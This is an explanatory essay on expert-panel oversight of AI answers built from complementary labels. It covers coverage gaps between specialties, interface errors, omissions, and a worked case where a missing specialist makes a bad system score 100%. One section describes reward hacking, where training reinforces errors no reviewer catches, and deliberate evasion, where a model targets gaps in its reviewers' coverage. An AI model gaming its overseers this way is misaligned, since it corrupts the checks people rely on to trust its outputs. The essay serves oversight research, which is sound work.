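# Wrong answers that no specialist vetoes: gaps between expert domains in AI oversight

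## What does a panel of narrow experts check?

*Scalable Oversight*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, defines scalable oversight as the problem of reliably supervising what AI systems produce, even as the systems become smarter than humans. One approach splits the checking among narrow experts, each of whom rules out what is wrong in their own field. In the usual illustration, a patient has symptoms that touch several organ systems, an AI system names a disease, and no single doctor in the hospital knows enough to say whether the AI is right. A cardiologist can still say "this is not a heart disease". That removes some of the candidates, and an oncologist may be able to remove others, but the cardiologist's answer doesn't identify the true disease.

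The example comes from *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The paper turns such statements into a full method for evaluating AI systems. The method's weakness is that a wrong answer may contain nothing that any of the doctors can recognize as wrong.

### Why anyone would split the checking

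Hard diagnoses already exceed what one doctor can manage. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) turned 304 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine into exercises in which a doctor or a model asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. Microsoft's AI system, running on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 85.5% of them. Twenty-one practicing physicians averaged 20% on the cases they completed. The physicians worked without colleagues or textbooks, so their score is a poor guide to what a hospital can do, but it fits King and Nori's remark that no single physician can cover the whole series of cases. These cases also had a published diagnosis to score against, and oversight gets difficult without one.

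Experts keep getting narrower. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2008) argues that as a field's knowledge grows, newcomers have to learn more to reach its frontier, so they study longer or cover less ground. In US patent records, the average team grew from 1.73 inventors in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century. Inventors who patent alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% rise in specialization per decade.

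Surgeons are also subspecializing more. Karadakic, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspecialization of Surgical Specialties in the US*, grouped surgeons by the procedures they billed to Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. Across five specialties, the share of subspecialists rose from 38% in 2000 to 58% in 2021. Medicare's labels put it at 10% and 16%, so anyone who recruited reviewers by official title would misjudge what many of them do. Even "cardiologist" is a simplification, since *Laboratory and Medicine 2.1* lists interventional cardiologists and cardiac electrophysiologists among the newer subspecialists, along with ear-nose-throat doctors who focus only on the small bones of the ear. According to the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS, 2025), US boards certify doctors in 38 specialties and 89 subspecialties, so a panel with one doctor from each would have 127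 members.

AI answers can still span more fields than one specialist can check. In the benchmark *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models averaged 38.6% on 602 questions within one main discipline and 32.0% on 514 questions that crossed biology, chemistry and materials science. The gap is modest, and the cross-disciplinary questions may be harder for other reasons, but it suggests that models err somewhat more often where fewer people can check them.

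People also rely on AI most where they are least able to check it. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (Hayati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 researchers who used ChatGPT and its Deep Research mode on their own projects for one to two weeks. While 80% reported high confidence in their primary field, only about 27% did in their secondary one. They scrutinized the output closely in their primary field but valued it most in their secondary field. The sample is small, but the mechanism is plausible even without a larger one.

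In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, largely the work of an unreleased model, on 372 open problems in fields from algebra and geometry to theoretical computer science. Even experts cannot understand some of the papers, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), and OpenAI later corrected or withdrew several. The collection covers too many fields for any single mathematician to referee, though any one paper may need only one or two kinds of specialist.

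### Labels that name a wrong option

In machine learning, a label is information that a person attaches to an example to train or score a system. An ordinary label gives the right option, while a complementary label gives a wrong one, for example "this picture does not show a cat".

Complementary labels, which name a class that an item does not belong to, began as a way to save money. In *Learning from Complementary Labels*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) had in mind crowdworkers, who label data online for small payments and can name a wrong class faster than they can find the right one in a long list. They also suggested picking one class at random and asking the worker whether the item belongs to it. A yes gives an ordinary label and a no gives a complementary one.

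A complementary label gives less information than an ordinary label when there are more than two options. With two options the labels are equivalent, since "not the first" means "the second", but with K options a complementary label leaves K − 1 candidates. Ishida and colleagues showed that a system can still learn from complementary labels alone, because the errors average out over many examples, provided each wrong class is equally likely to be named. In their test on handwritten digits, simple classifiers that learned this way were about 95% accurate with three digits to tell apart and between 56% and 59% accurate with all ten. Accuracy fell partly because telling ten digits apart is harder, and partly because "not a 7" is less informative when nine digits remain.

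The condition that all wrong classes are equally likely fails if people choose the wrong class themselves. They draw on the item's content and their own experience, as *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) points out, so some wrong classes turn up far more often than others. An item can also have several complementary labels, as happens when an organizer asks a whole panel instead of one member. Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2019) extended the mathematics to this case in *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*.

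Yin and colleagues use the same label for a different reason. A crowdworker could find the right class with enough patience, but a cardiologist may be unable to name a disease of the nervous system, in which case "not a heart disease" is the best information they can give.

### The protocol, step by step

Yin and colleagues start with a multiple-choice question with K options and recruit one specialist for each option. In a medical version with four options, these might be heart disease, digestive disease, disease of the nervous system and cancer. The organizer picks one specialist uniformly at random and asks whether that specialist's option is the correct answer. The organizer gives the question an ordinary label if the specialist says yes and a complementary label if the specialist says no.

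The random draw satisfies the condition that Ishida and colleagues needed. Each specialist has a 1/K chance of being the one who answers. If the replies are truthful, exactly one specialist would say yes, so the probability of a no is (K − 1)/K. Given a no, the chance that it concerns any particular wrong option is 1/K divided by (K − 1)/K, or 1/(K − 1), which is the same for every wrong option.

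The AI system answers the same question separately, and the organizer compares its choice with the label.

| Specialist's reply about option k | Label | If the AI chose k | If the AI chose another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | ordinary | the AI is right | the AI is wrong |
| No | complementary | the AI is wrong | still open |

Most of the difficulty is in the bottom right cell. Suppose the cardiologist says no and the AI chose digestive disease. The AI has avoided the one option known to be wrong, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because a random guess among the three remaining options would still be wrong two times in three. Yin and colleagues correct for this with a formula that recovers average accuracy over many questions, but it cannot show whether any individual answer in that cell is right. They tested the formula on labels generated from known answers, not on replies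 from working experts.

The specialist in this protocol judges the question without seeing the AI's answer, so a fluent explanation cannot sway them. This design also limits the method to tasks where someone can list the options and assign each one to a specialist. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that some open-ended tasks will fit with slight restructuring. In software debugging, for instance, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the bug is in theirs.

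A treatment plan or an engineering design does not divide up so neatly, so the natural arrangement is a panel of specialists who all read the AI's answer and look for errors in their own fields. A specialist here is a human or another AI system that can judge errors in only one field. A veto is a specialist's statement that the answer is wrong in that field. The reasoning behind the multiple-choice protocol still applies, but its guarantees do not, because nobody has shown that the fields together cover every way a treatment plan can be wrong.

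### No veto, confirmation, and "outside my field"

When a cardiologist says no, they may mean that the patient does not have a heart disease, which rules out a diagnosis, or only that they decline to judge the case, which rules out nothing. Yin and colleagues blur these two meanings in a caption that describes the weak signal as experts being "not capable of solving the task", although their protocol records a no as proof that the option is wrong. If a cardiologist says no out of unfamiliarity and the patient does have an unusual heart disease, the organizer records a false label. The protocol does not let experts answer "I can't tell". Yin and colleagues discuss uncertain replies and overlapping fields only among their limitations, as a type of noise that other variants of the method could handle.

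A confirmation, in which a specialist says that the answer is right, is stronger than either statement. The multiple-choice protocol allows confirmations because each option belongs wholly to one specialist. When an answer draws on several fields, there may be nobody on the panel who can confirm all of it. A cardiologist, for example, can honestly say only that the cardiac part is sound.

A specialist may raise no objection for several reasons. Suppose the AI has diagnosed a rare hormonal disorder that affects the heart, and the cardiologist on the panel stays silent. The cardiologist may have checked every claim about the heart and found them all correct, or the answer may have contained too little about the heart to check. The cardiologist may have overlooked a cardiac error they could have caught, which is an in-field miss. They may also have had a doubt that fell short of a veto, run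 out of time, or never received the case. Only the careful check is evidence for the diagnosis, and only for its cardiac part. An organizer who records only vetoes cannot tell these situations apart.

*Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) allows an item to have any number of complementary labels and treats an item with none as unlabeled data. An answer that no panel member objects to should also count as unlabeled, unless the organizer knows what each member looked at. In practice, it is tempting to treat the lack of objections as approval.

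Some errors would get through even if every specialist read everything with perfect attention, because no one on the panel has the knowledge to detect them. A coverage gap is a set of such possible errors, and an escaping error is a wrong answer that falls in a coverage gap, so that no specialist vetoes it. More careful reading reduces in-field misses but not escaping errors.

### When the panel's verdict becomes a target

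Developers can use the panel's verdicts to improve a system as well as to measure it. Yin and colleagues did something close to this when they used scores from complementary labels to guide an automated search for better AI workflows.

The more common route is reinforcement learning. A model produces answers, a grader gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it amounts to a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. In group-relative training, best known in the form of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the policy generates several answers to the same question and the training procedure scores each against the others, typically by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

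Suppose the reward is 1 if no specialist vetoes an answer and 0 if anyone does. The policy writes four answers. Specialists veto two, pass one that is right, and pass one that is wrong in a way nobody on the panel can detect. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each passing answer scores +1 and each vetoed answer scores −1, and training reinforces the undetected error as strongly as the right answer.

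Escaping errors and in-field misses both produce false positives, where a grader accepts a wrong answer. The opposite mistake is a false veto, where a grader vetoes a right answer. *CLImage* (2023) offers some evidence on how often people wrongly rule out the truth. Crowdworkers who had to name a class that a picture did not belong to named its true class 3.93% of the time on a ten-class dataset, compared with 10% for random choice. They were not specialists, and vetoing a diagnosis is a harder judgment, so this figure is at best a rough indication of how often specialists would issue false vetoes.

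Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, the thing the reward was meant to measure. A model can do this without planning to, because if some wrong answers reliably pass, they earn reward and training can make them more common. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, said that AIs with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it. Deliberate evasion is narrower, and means that a model uses what it knows about its reviewers to place an error where none of them will detect it.

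The 2026 experiments closest to this situation use a single grader or a written list of criteria, so applying their results to a panel of separate specialists is partly inference. There are three questions about such a panel. First, do any wrong answers still pass if every member catches all the errors they can detect? Second, does the share of wrong answers among those nobody vetoes rise when developers select or train a model to pass the panel? Third, can a model that knows who is on the panel find and target the gaps in its coverage?

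## What kinds of wrong answer can pass every expert?

When a question has a closed list of options and only one is right, the organizer can catch every wrong answer by asking a reliable specialist about each option. In the earlier medical question with four options, if the patient has cancer and the AI system chose digestive disease, the gastroenterologist says no. The panel would catch this mistake even without the gastroenterologist, because the oncologist would say yes to cancer and only one option can be right.

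Yin and colleagues ask one specialist per question. The organizer exposes a wrong answer only by drawing the specialist for the option the AI chose or the one for the right option. With K options, the chance of that is 2/K, or one half when there are four, so a single draw often leaves a wrong answer unexposed. Asking more members of the same panel solves this sampling problem.

If every expert is reliable and has answered, a wrong answer can pass only if nobody on the panel covers that kind of error or if no single field is enough to recognize it. Neither can happen when the AI chooses from a closed list, because the only possible error is choosing option k when another option is correct, and specialist k can judge that. A treatment plan or a bridge design could contain errors of either kind.

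### The gap as a set

Let E be the set of wrong answers that an AI system could give to a question. For each specialist i on a panel of n, the detection set Dᵢ contains the members of E that this specialist is able to recognize as wrong. Together the specialists can detect everything in the union of these sets, and the coverage gap G is the rest:

G = E \ (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ)

Every wrong answer in the gap G is an escaping error. Suppose there are ten possible wrong answers, a cardiologist can detect numbers 1 to 4, and a nephrologist (a kidney specialist) can detect numbers 3 to 7. The gap consists of numbers 8, 9 and 10. If the cardiologist is tired and overlooks number 2, it also passes, but as an in-field miss. If the cardiologist overlooks number 3, the nephrologist may still catch it. Careful reading can prevent in-field misses, but the three errors in the gap will still pass.

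Each member of E is a whole answer, so an answer with several mistakes escapes a veto only if no expert can detect any of them.

What a specialist is "able to recognize" depends on time and material, so a detection set only makes sense for a stated amount of both. A nephrologist with a week and a library can detect more than the same nephrologist with ten minutes. Detection must also mean telling wrong answers apart from right ones, because a specialist who vetoed everything would catch all of E but also reject every right answer. If a specialist can't distinguish a wrong answer from some right answer, they must pass both or veto both, and a specialist who never issues a false veto must pass both.

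A wrong answer can pass every expert for at least five reasons: a field has no specialist, parts that are acceptable on their own conflict, small departures add up, something is missing that nobody was responsible for noticing, or the answer addresses the wrong question. Several of these can apply to the same answer.

The simplest case is an error in a field that has no specialist among the reviewers, and how much goes unnoticed depends on which field is missing. In *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015) took the drugs that a UK guideline recommends for type 2 diabetes and looked for warnings about patients who also have one of 11 other common conditions. They found 32 potentially serious conflicts between a drug and a condition, 27 of them involving chronic kidney disease. Specialists in the other ten conditions could know their own fields perfectly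 and still have no grounds to object to those 27. The counting rules exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because Dumbreck and colleagues counted dose-adjustment warnings for kidney disease but not for the other conditions. Without those 14 warnings, kidney disease still accounts for 13 of the remaining 18 conflicts.

### Two safe prescriptions and an unsafe plan

In an interface error, each part of the answer is acceptable in its own field but the combination is wrong. Such an error could occur in Yin and colleagues' debugging example, in which each engineer says whether a bug is in their component. If the bug lies in how two components exchange data, every engineer may truthfully report that their own component works.

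A medical example with invented numbers shows why stricter specialists would not help. A cardiologist reviews a blood-pressure drug, and a rheumatologist, who treats joint disease, reviews an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Each drug has a limit of 10 units a day. Each unit of either drug lowers the patient's kidney function by 2 points, and the patient can safely lose 30 points in total. Nobody on the panel checks kidney function. The AI proposes x = 8 units of the blood-pressure drug and y = 9 units of the painkiller.

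| Quantity | Value | Limit | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-pressure drug, x | 8 units | 10 units | cardiologist, no veto |
| Painkiller, y | 9 units | 10 units | rheumatologist, no veto |
| Loss of kidney function, 2x + 2y | 34 points | 30 points | nobody |

Suppose the cardiologist's verdict depends only on x and the rheumatologist's only on y. The cardiologist must then give the unsafe plan (8, 9) the same verdict as (8, 3), and the rheumatologist must give it the same verdict as (2, 9). Both of those plans are safe, with a loss of 22 points each. So if neither specialist ever vetoes a safe plan, neither can veto (8, 9).

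The same argument applies to every unsafe pair of doses within the two limits. Any dose of one drug up to 10 units is safe when the dose of the other is zero, so specialists who avoid false vetoes must accept all of these doses. They therefore accept every unsafe combination within the limits, where x + y is more than 15. These combinations fill one eighth of the square formed by plotting the permitted doses of each drug.

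The specialists could block all the unsafe plans by lowering both limits to 7.5 units, but they would then veto more than a third of the safe area of the square, including plans such as (9, 2). No other pair of separate limits blocks every unsafe plan while vetoing less of the safe area. To do better, someone has to judge x and y together. To do this, the cardiologist would have to know what the painkiller does to the kidneys, as well as both doses.

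Real cardiologists often do know, because a similar interaction has a nickname, the "triple whammy." The name refers to combining an anti-inflammatory painkiller with a diuretic and a drug that acts on the renin-angiotensin system, which regulates blood pressure. *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors* (2025) covers 41,904 Japanese patients who already took the other two drugs when they started on a painkiller. Acute kidney injury was about twice as frequent with the painkiller as without it (a rate ratio of 2.08), although only 54 of these patients developed it. A second analysis, which compared patients with themselves at other times, showed a smaller increase (an odds ratio of 1.44).

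It is less clear that all three drugs matter. In *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues (2026) found the full combination no riskier than the diuretic and the painkiller together without the third drug. A harmful pair is still enough for an interface error if one doctor prescribes the diuretic and another prescribes the painkiller.

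### Departures, omissions and wrong questions

A wrong answer can also pass when each specialist sees a weakness but rightly considers it too small for a veto, unlike in the prescription example, where neither specialist had anything to report. Suppose five engineers each review one part of a design and would veto a part with more than a 5% chance of failing, and every part has a 4% chance. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one part fails is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. The design is wrong for a client who can accept at most a 10% chance of failure, even though all five engineers applied their own standard correctly. The engineers had most of the information needed to see this, but a system that records only vetoes loses it.

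Omissions are harder to see because they give specialists nothing to object to. Three specialists may each approve the drug in their own field while nobody notices that the plan doesn't tell the patient when to come back. Specialists can be expected to look for missing items that belong to their own field, but if an item belongs to no one's field, the plan looks complete to everybody.

AI systems sometimes leave out important recommendations. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real written consultations between physicians and specialists. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A plan that recommended nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Specialists would certainly object to such a plan, but they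 have less reason to object to one that makes ten sensible recommendations and omits an eleventh.

Wu and colleagues could count omissions because they first built a list of possible actions for each case. Eight language models suggested the actions, and three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each one. So specialists could recognize how important an action was once they saw it on a list. We can't tell from the results how many of these omissions the same physicians would have noticed by reading only the AI's plan, which is what a veto panel does.

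Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which seem especially likely to be no single field's responsibility. Some may not be serious, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Human specialists also leave things out. In the source cases, 61% needed minor changes to the recommendations, such as additional tests, or more details about the patient when other specialists reviewed them.

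An answer can also be complete and sound in every part and still address the wrong question. In *Errors of the Third Kind* (1957), Allyn Kimball described this error among consulting statisticians as giving the right answer to the wrong problem. Suppose a patient asks whether to have an operation at all, and the AI replies with an excellent comparison of two surgical techniques. A surgeon, an anesthetist and a radiologist can each check their part and find nothing wrong, because none of them has the task of comparing the answer with the patient's question.

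Mathematics has a clean example, since a computer can check every step of a proof. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of review. A proof assistant such as Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone must separately check whether that statement means the same as the original problem. A translation into formal code can be valid and have a valid proof, yet change the problem's meaning.

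In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A person who translates a question about differences into natural numbers can therefore prove that a difference is never negative. Every line of the proof is valid, but the result is false for ordinary subtraction, and checking the lines more carefully would not reveal the error.

### How an in-field miss differs

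An error is an in-field miss rather than an escaping error if at least one of the same specialists would veto the answer on a second review, with full attention but no new knowledge. Each type of escaping error closely resembles a kind of in-field miss.

| Type of escaping error | A similar error that is an in-field miss |
|---|---|
| Field without a specialist | A nephrologist is on the panel but overlooks a dose that is dangerous for damaged kidneys |
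| Interface error | The cardiologist overlooks a dose of 12 units, above the drug's own limit of 10 |
| Small departures that add up | One part has a 9% chance of failing, and a careless calculation puts it at 4% |
| Omission nobody is responsible for noticing | The cardiologist fails to notice that a standard heart drug is missing |
| Wrong question | The organizer asked a reviewer to compare the answer with the question, and the reviewer skimmed it |

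A second cardiologist may catch what the first overlooked, but if the two have the same knowledge and the same task, the second adds nothing to the panel's detection sets.

### Cases in which nobody was trying to pass a review

Doctors and engineers made errors of these types long before anyone trained an AI system against reviewers. In the following cases, nobody was adjusting a plan to get it past a panel, so errors can evidently get past every expert without that pressure. We cannot use these cases to estimate how common such errors are in AI answers, because none involves AI and the investigators looked specifically at places where fields meet or where something had already gone wrong.

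A clinical guideline is a set of treatment recommendations, usually for a single disease, so it is a rough stand-in for one specialist. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) applied several guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung condition). Where the guidelines left a choice, the researchers tried to keep the treatment simple and cheap.

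She still ended up with 12 drugs, to take in 19 doses at five times of the day, along with 14 activities such as exercise and foot care. The drugs would cost her $406 a month. Some of the recommendations also clashed. The painkiller for her joints could raise her blood pressure and weaken the diuretic meant to lower it. Together with the aspirin for her diabetes, it increased the risk of bleeding. The osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise, while the diabetes guideline contained a warning against it for some patients with advanced nerve damage.

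These clashes are interface errors. The workload is closer to small departures that add up, because each item is reasonable but the total may be more than she can manage. It is also an omission, since Boyd and colleagues reviewed guidelines for nine diseases and found that none addressed the overall burden of treatment.

One invented patient cannot show how often this happens, and other doctors might have chosen a slightly different regimen. The guidelines were also not strictly divided by field. Seven of the nine included advice for patients with one other chronic disease, but such advice was rare for patients with three or more.

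Dumbreck and colleagues measured the same problem on a larger scale. They took the drugs recommended in three guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, for type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure. A general practitioner and two pharmacists used the British National Formulary, the standard UK reference on medicines, to look for dangerous combinations between those drugs and drugs from all 12 guidelines in the study.

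| Starting guideline | Potentially serious drug pairs | Warnings in that guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 133 | two interactions |
| Depression | 89 | only bleeding when certain antidepressants meet aspirin or similar painkillers |
| Heart failure | 111 | none |

"Potentially serious" refers to how harmful an interaction would be if it occurred, not how likely it is. Around four fifths of the pairs involved only second-line drugs from the starting guideline, which doctors give to only some patients. Guideline writers also expect doctors to use their own judgment, so the missing warnings do not mean that all these combinations reached patients.

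A general practitioner and two pharmacists found the interactions using a reference book that doctors across the UK already use. A panel that includes a pharmacist can therefore catch an error that falls in the coverage gap of a panel of disease specialists, although the number of combinations to check grows quickly as fields are added.

The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter is a more complicated case. After its launch in December 1998, the spacecraft occasionally fired its thrusters to slow the spinning wheels that controlled its orientation. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), software on the ground reported the impulse from each firing to the navigation team in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software expected newton-seconds, so they underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45.

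A single firing caused only a small error. But the spacecraft's asymmetrical solar array made momentum build up, and engineers had dropped a planned daily flip that would have canceled it. They did not tell the navigators, so the firings came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Over nine months the errors added up to about 170 kilometers. The navigators had aimed to pass 226 kilometers above Mars at the closest point. A later estimate put the actual altitude at 57 kilometers, below the 80 the spacecraft needed to survive.

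The mismatch has the form of an interface error, since an impulse in pound-seconds is correct until someone reads it as newton-seconds. It also resembles small departures that add up, since the error built up over nine months. Yet people could have caught it by comparing the file with the written specification, which required newton-seconds. *Lost In Translation* (NASA, 2009) reports that investigators found no evidence of complete end-to-end testing of the software.

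The navigators also had a chance to catch the error. In April 1999, within about a week of starting to use the corrected files, they saw signs that something was wrong with the thruster data. The effect was hard to measure because most of the thrust was at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, and their tracking could not observe it directly. They discussed the discrepancy by email but never entered it in the formal problem-reporting system. At least part of the failure was therefore an in-field miss, by the test of whether a second, fully attentive review would have caught it.

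## What does a field without an expert do to the measured accuracy?

Yin and colleagues derive a formula that estimates an AI system's accuracy from specialists' vetoes. It applies to multiple-choice panels with one reliable specialist for each option, which have no coverage gap. If one specialist is missing and the organizer uses the formula anyway, the estimate can be 100% for a system that is right on only a quarter of the questions.

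### From vetoes to accuracy

Let A be the share of questions that the AI system answers correctly. The organizer doesn't know A but can observe q, the share of questions with a complementary label on which the system's answer differs from that label.

A right answer always differs from the label, because the label names a wrong option. A wrong answer matches the label only if the label happens to name that particular option. There are K − 1 wrong options, each equally likely to be the label, so a wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Adding the two cases gives

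q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives the estimator:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, the estimated accuracy is 3q − 2, where q is the share of answers that differ from the complementary label. A wrong answer differs from the label two times in three. If a system gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, those 700 answers and about 200 of the 300 wrong ones differ from the label. So q is about 0.9, and the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, which matches the system's true accuracy.

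The same formula can be written as 1 − A = (K − 1)(1 − q). With four options, each veto of the system's answer therefore counts as three errors, one that the specialist caught and two that presumably went unnoticed because the organizer asked about a different option. If no specialist vetoes any of the system's answers, the formula implies that the system made no errors.

All of this depends on every wrong option being equally likely to become the label. If people named the most plausible wrong option, and the system always chose that option when it was wrong, a system with 70% accuracy would have q = 0.7 and an estimate of 10%. If they named options so absurd that the system never chose them, the estimate would be 100%. Yin and colleagues warn that asking for the most plausible wrong option would break their assumption. Their random draw prevents both problems if every option has a truthful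 specialist.

Complementary labels also give a noisier estimate. The variance is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n with n complementary labels and A(1 − A)/n with n ordinary ones. To get the same precision, the organizer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels for every ordinary one, which is about 3.9 with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 with sixteen options and 20% accuracy.

### Tests on a complete panel

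Yin and colleagues first tried the formula on four sets of exam-style questions: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), MedQA (US medical licensing), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH (mathematics problems converted to multiple choice). They tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano on MATH and GPT-5-nano on the other three sets. Each estimate used 300 labels, or 120 for GPQA. The ranges below are standard deviations over three runs.

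| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy on all questions | Estimate from ordinary labels | Estimate from as many complementary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 1.7 | 77.0 ± 12.5 |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.4 | 92.7 ± 1.5 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 1.7 | 59.2 ± 3.8 |
| MATH | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6 ± 3.9 | 48.4 ± 10.8 |
| MATH, reasoning step by step | 5 | 83.9% | 84.9 ± 0.8 | 80.4 ± 2.8 |

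The averages are close to the reference, but the spread across runs is large on MMLU-Pro, as the variance formula predicts for ten options. A single MMLU-Pro run could easily be off by ten points.

Combining both kinds of label improves the estimate. Inverse-variance weighting averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. Maximum likelihood finds the accuracy that makes both sets of results most probable. Across the benchmarks, the two methods missed the reference by about 1.4 and 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels alone, though they also used more labels.

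Two other datasets resemble work that specialists might divide among themselves. In the first, the system had to match Japanese company reports to one of 16 industries. With 496 reports, its estimated accuracy was 19.4% from ordinary labels and 10.8% from complementary labels, and the complementary estimate had an average within-run standard deviation of 16 points. After Yin and colleagues extended the dataset to 3,269 reports, the estimates were 21.7% from ordinary labels and 26.6% from complementary labels, and the standard deviation of the complementary estimate fell to 6 points. In the second dataset, the system had to sort medical abstracts by type of disease. The estimates were 70.4% from ordinary labels and 68.8% from complementary labels, each precise to about one point.

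Yin and colleagues searched for better AI workflows with ADAS and AFlow, two programs in which a language model proposes and revises workflows for answering questions. They scored each workflow with complementary labels instead of ordinary ones. On GPQA, MATH and the medical abstracts, the resulting workflows beat seven hand-designed ones. For each program, they reported the better of two variants, one scored by q and the other by the corrected estimate, which may slightly overstate the advantage.

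The two variants sometimes differed a lot. On GPQA, ADAS reached 47.2% with q and 42.4% with the correction; on the medical abstracts, it reached 61.6% and 67.8%. Chance differences between searches seem at least as likely an explanation as the one Yin and colleagues give, which is that the correction amplifies noise. The correction is a straight line with a positive slope, so it stretches real differences as much as noise and, given the same labels, ranks any set of workflows exactly as q does.

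The complementary labels in all of these tests came from answer keys, so they matched what a complete panel of infallible specialists would have said. The tests check the algebra and show how precise the estimates are, but they can't show what happens when a specialist is missing.

### A system that always answers D

Suppose a hospital has specialists for options A, B and C but nobody for D, and each option is the right answer equally often. For each question, the organizer asks one of the three specialists at random. For 1,200 questions, the expected replies are:

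| Right answer | Questions | Yes | "Not A" | "Not B" | "Not C" | "Not D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 300 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

A system that always answers D is right on 300 questions, or 25%. None of the 900 vetoes is against D, so q = 1 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 1 − 2 = 100%.

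A system that always answers A is also right 25% of the time. A third of the vetoes are against A, so q = 2/3 and the system's estimated accuracy is 0%. The two systems are equally bad, but anyone choosing between them by estimated accuracy would pick the one whose errors fall in the coverage gap.

A much better system can exploit the gap too. A system that correctly answers 60% of the questions about A, B and C, and answers D to every other question, is right 70% of the time. Its answers are always either right or D, so no specialist vetoes any of them and its estimated accuracy is also 100%.

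The usual measures of uncertainty would not show the organizer this error. One of the confidence bounds that Yin and colleagues derive gets tighter when the results vary less, and here they don't vary at all. With 900 vetoes, the 95% bound puts the accuracy of the always-D system within 3.4 points of 100%. Collecting more vetoes would tighten the bound around the same wrong number.

### Why no formula can fix this

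A better formula cannot correct for the missing specialist. The transition matrix shows why. This is a table of how often each complementary label occurs for each right answer, counting only questions on which a specialist said no.

| Right answer | "Not A" | "Not B" | "Not C" | "Not D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

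Because row D is the average of the other three rows, two hospitals can collect the same vetoes, a third of each kind, even when their right answers differ. Suppose the right answer to every vetoed question is D in the first hospital, while in the second it is A, B or C equally often and never D. The system that always answers D is then right on all of these questions in the first hospital and on none in the second. Any formula that uses only the vetoes and the system's answers must give both hospitals the same accuracy estimate, so it must be wrong by at least 50 points in one of them.

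The general version of the estimator has the same problem. For complementary labels that are not equally likely, *CLImage* describes a formula that multiplies by the inverse of the transition matrix. A missing specialist gives that matrix a column of zeros, so it has no inverse. According to *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015), a general correction for corrupted labels exists exactly when some linear operation can undo the corruption. Partial information about labels usually meets this condition, but a missing specialist is one of what the paper calls a few pathological cases that don't.

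### Rare vetoes and missing vetoes

Uneven complementary labels need not lower accuracy if the training method accounts for the unevenness. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* compares classifiers trained on handwritten digits under three labeling schemes. A method designed for equally likely wrong digits reached 87% accuracy when all nine were equally likely to be used as labels, 76% when some were more likely than others, and 29% when only three of the nine could be used for each true digit. A method given the transition matrix, which lists how likely each wrong digit is to be the label for each true digit, reached 97% to 99% under all three schemes and was most accurate under the third.

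In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) make labels uneven on purpose. They group similar images, fix four candidate labels for each group, and ask a vision-language model to name one that does not fit the image. Accuracy rose from 6% with uniform labels to 46% with uneven ones on a dataset with 100 classes, and from 4% to 32% on one with 200 classes.

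They attribute this to such labels leaving less uncertainty about the true class. But measuring that uncertainty would not reveal the gap in the hospital, because after "not A", B, C and D are equally likely whether or not the panel has a specialist for D.

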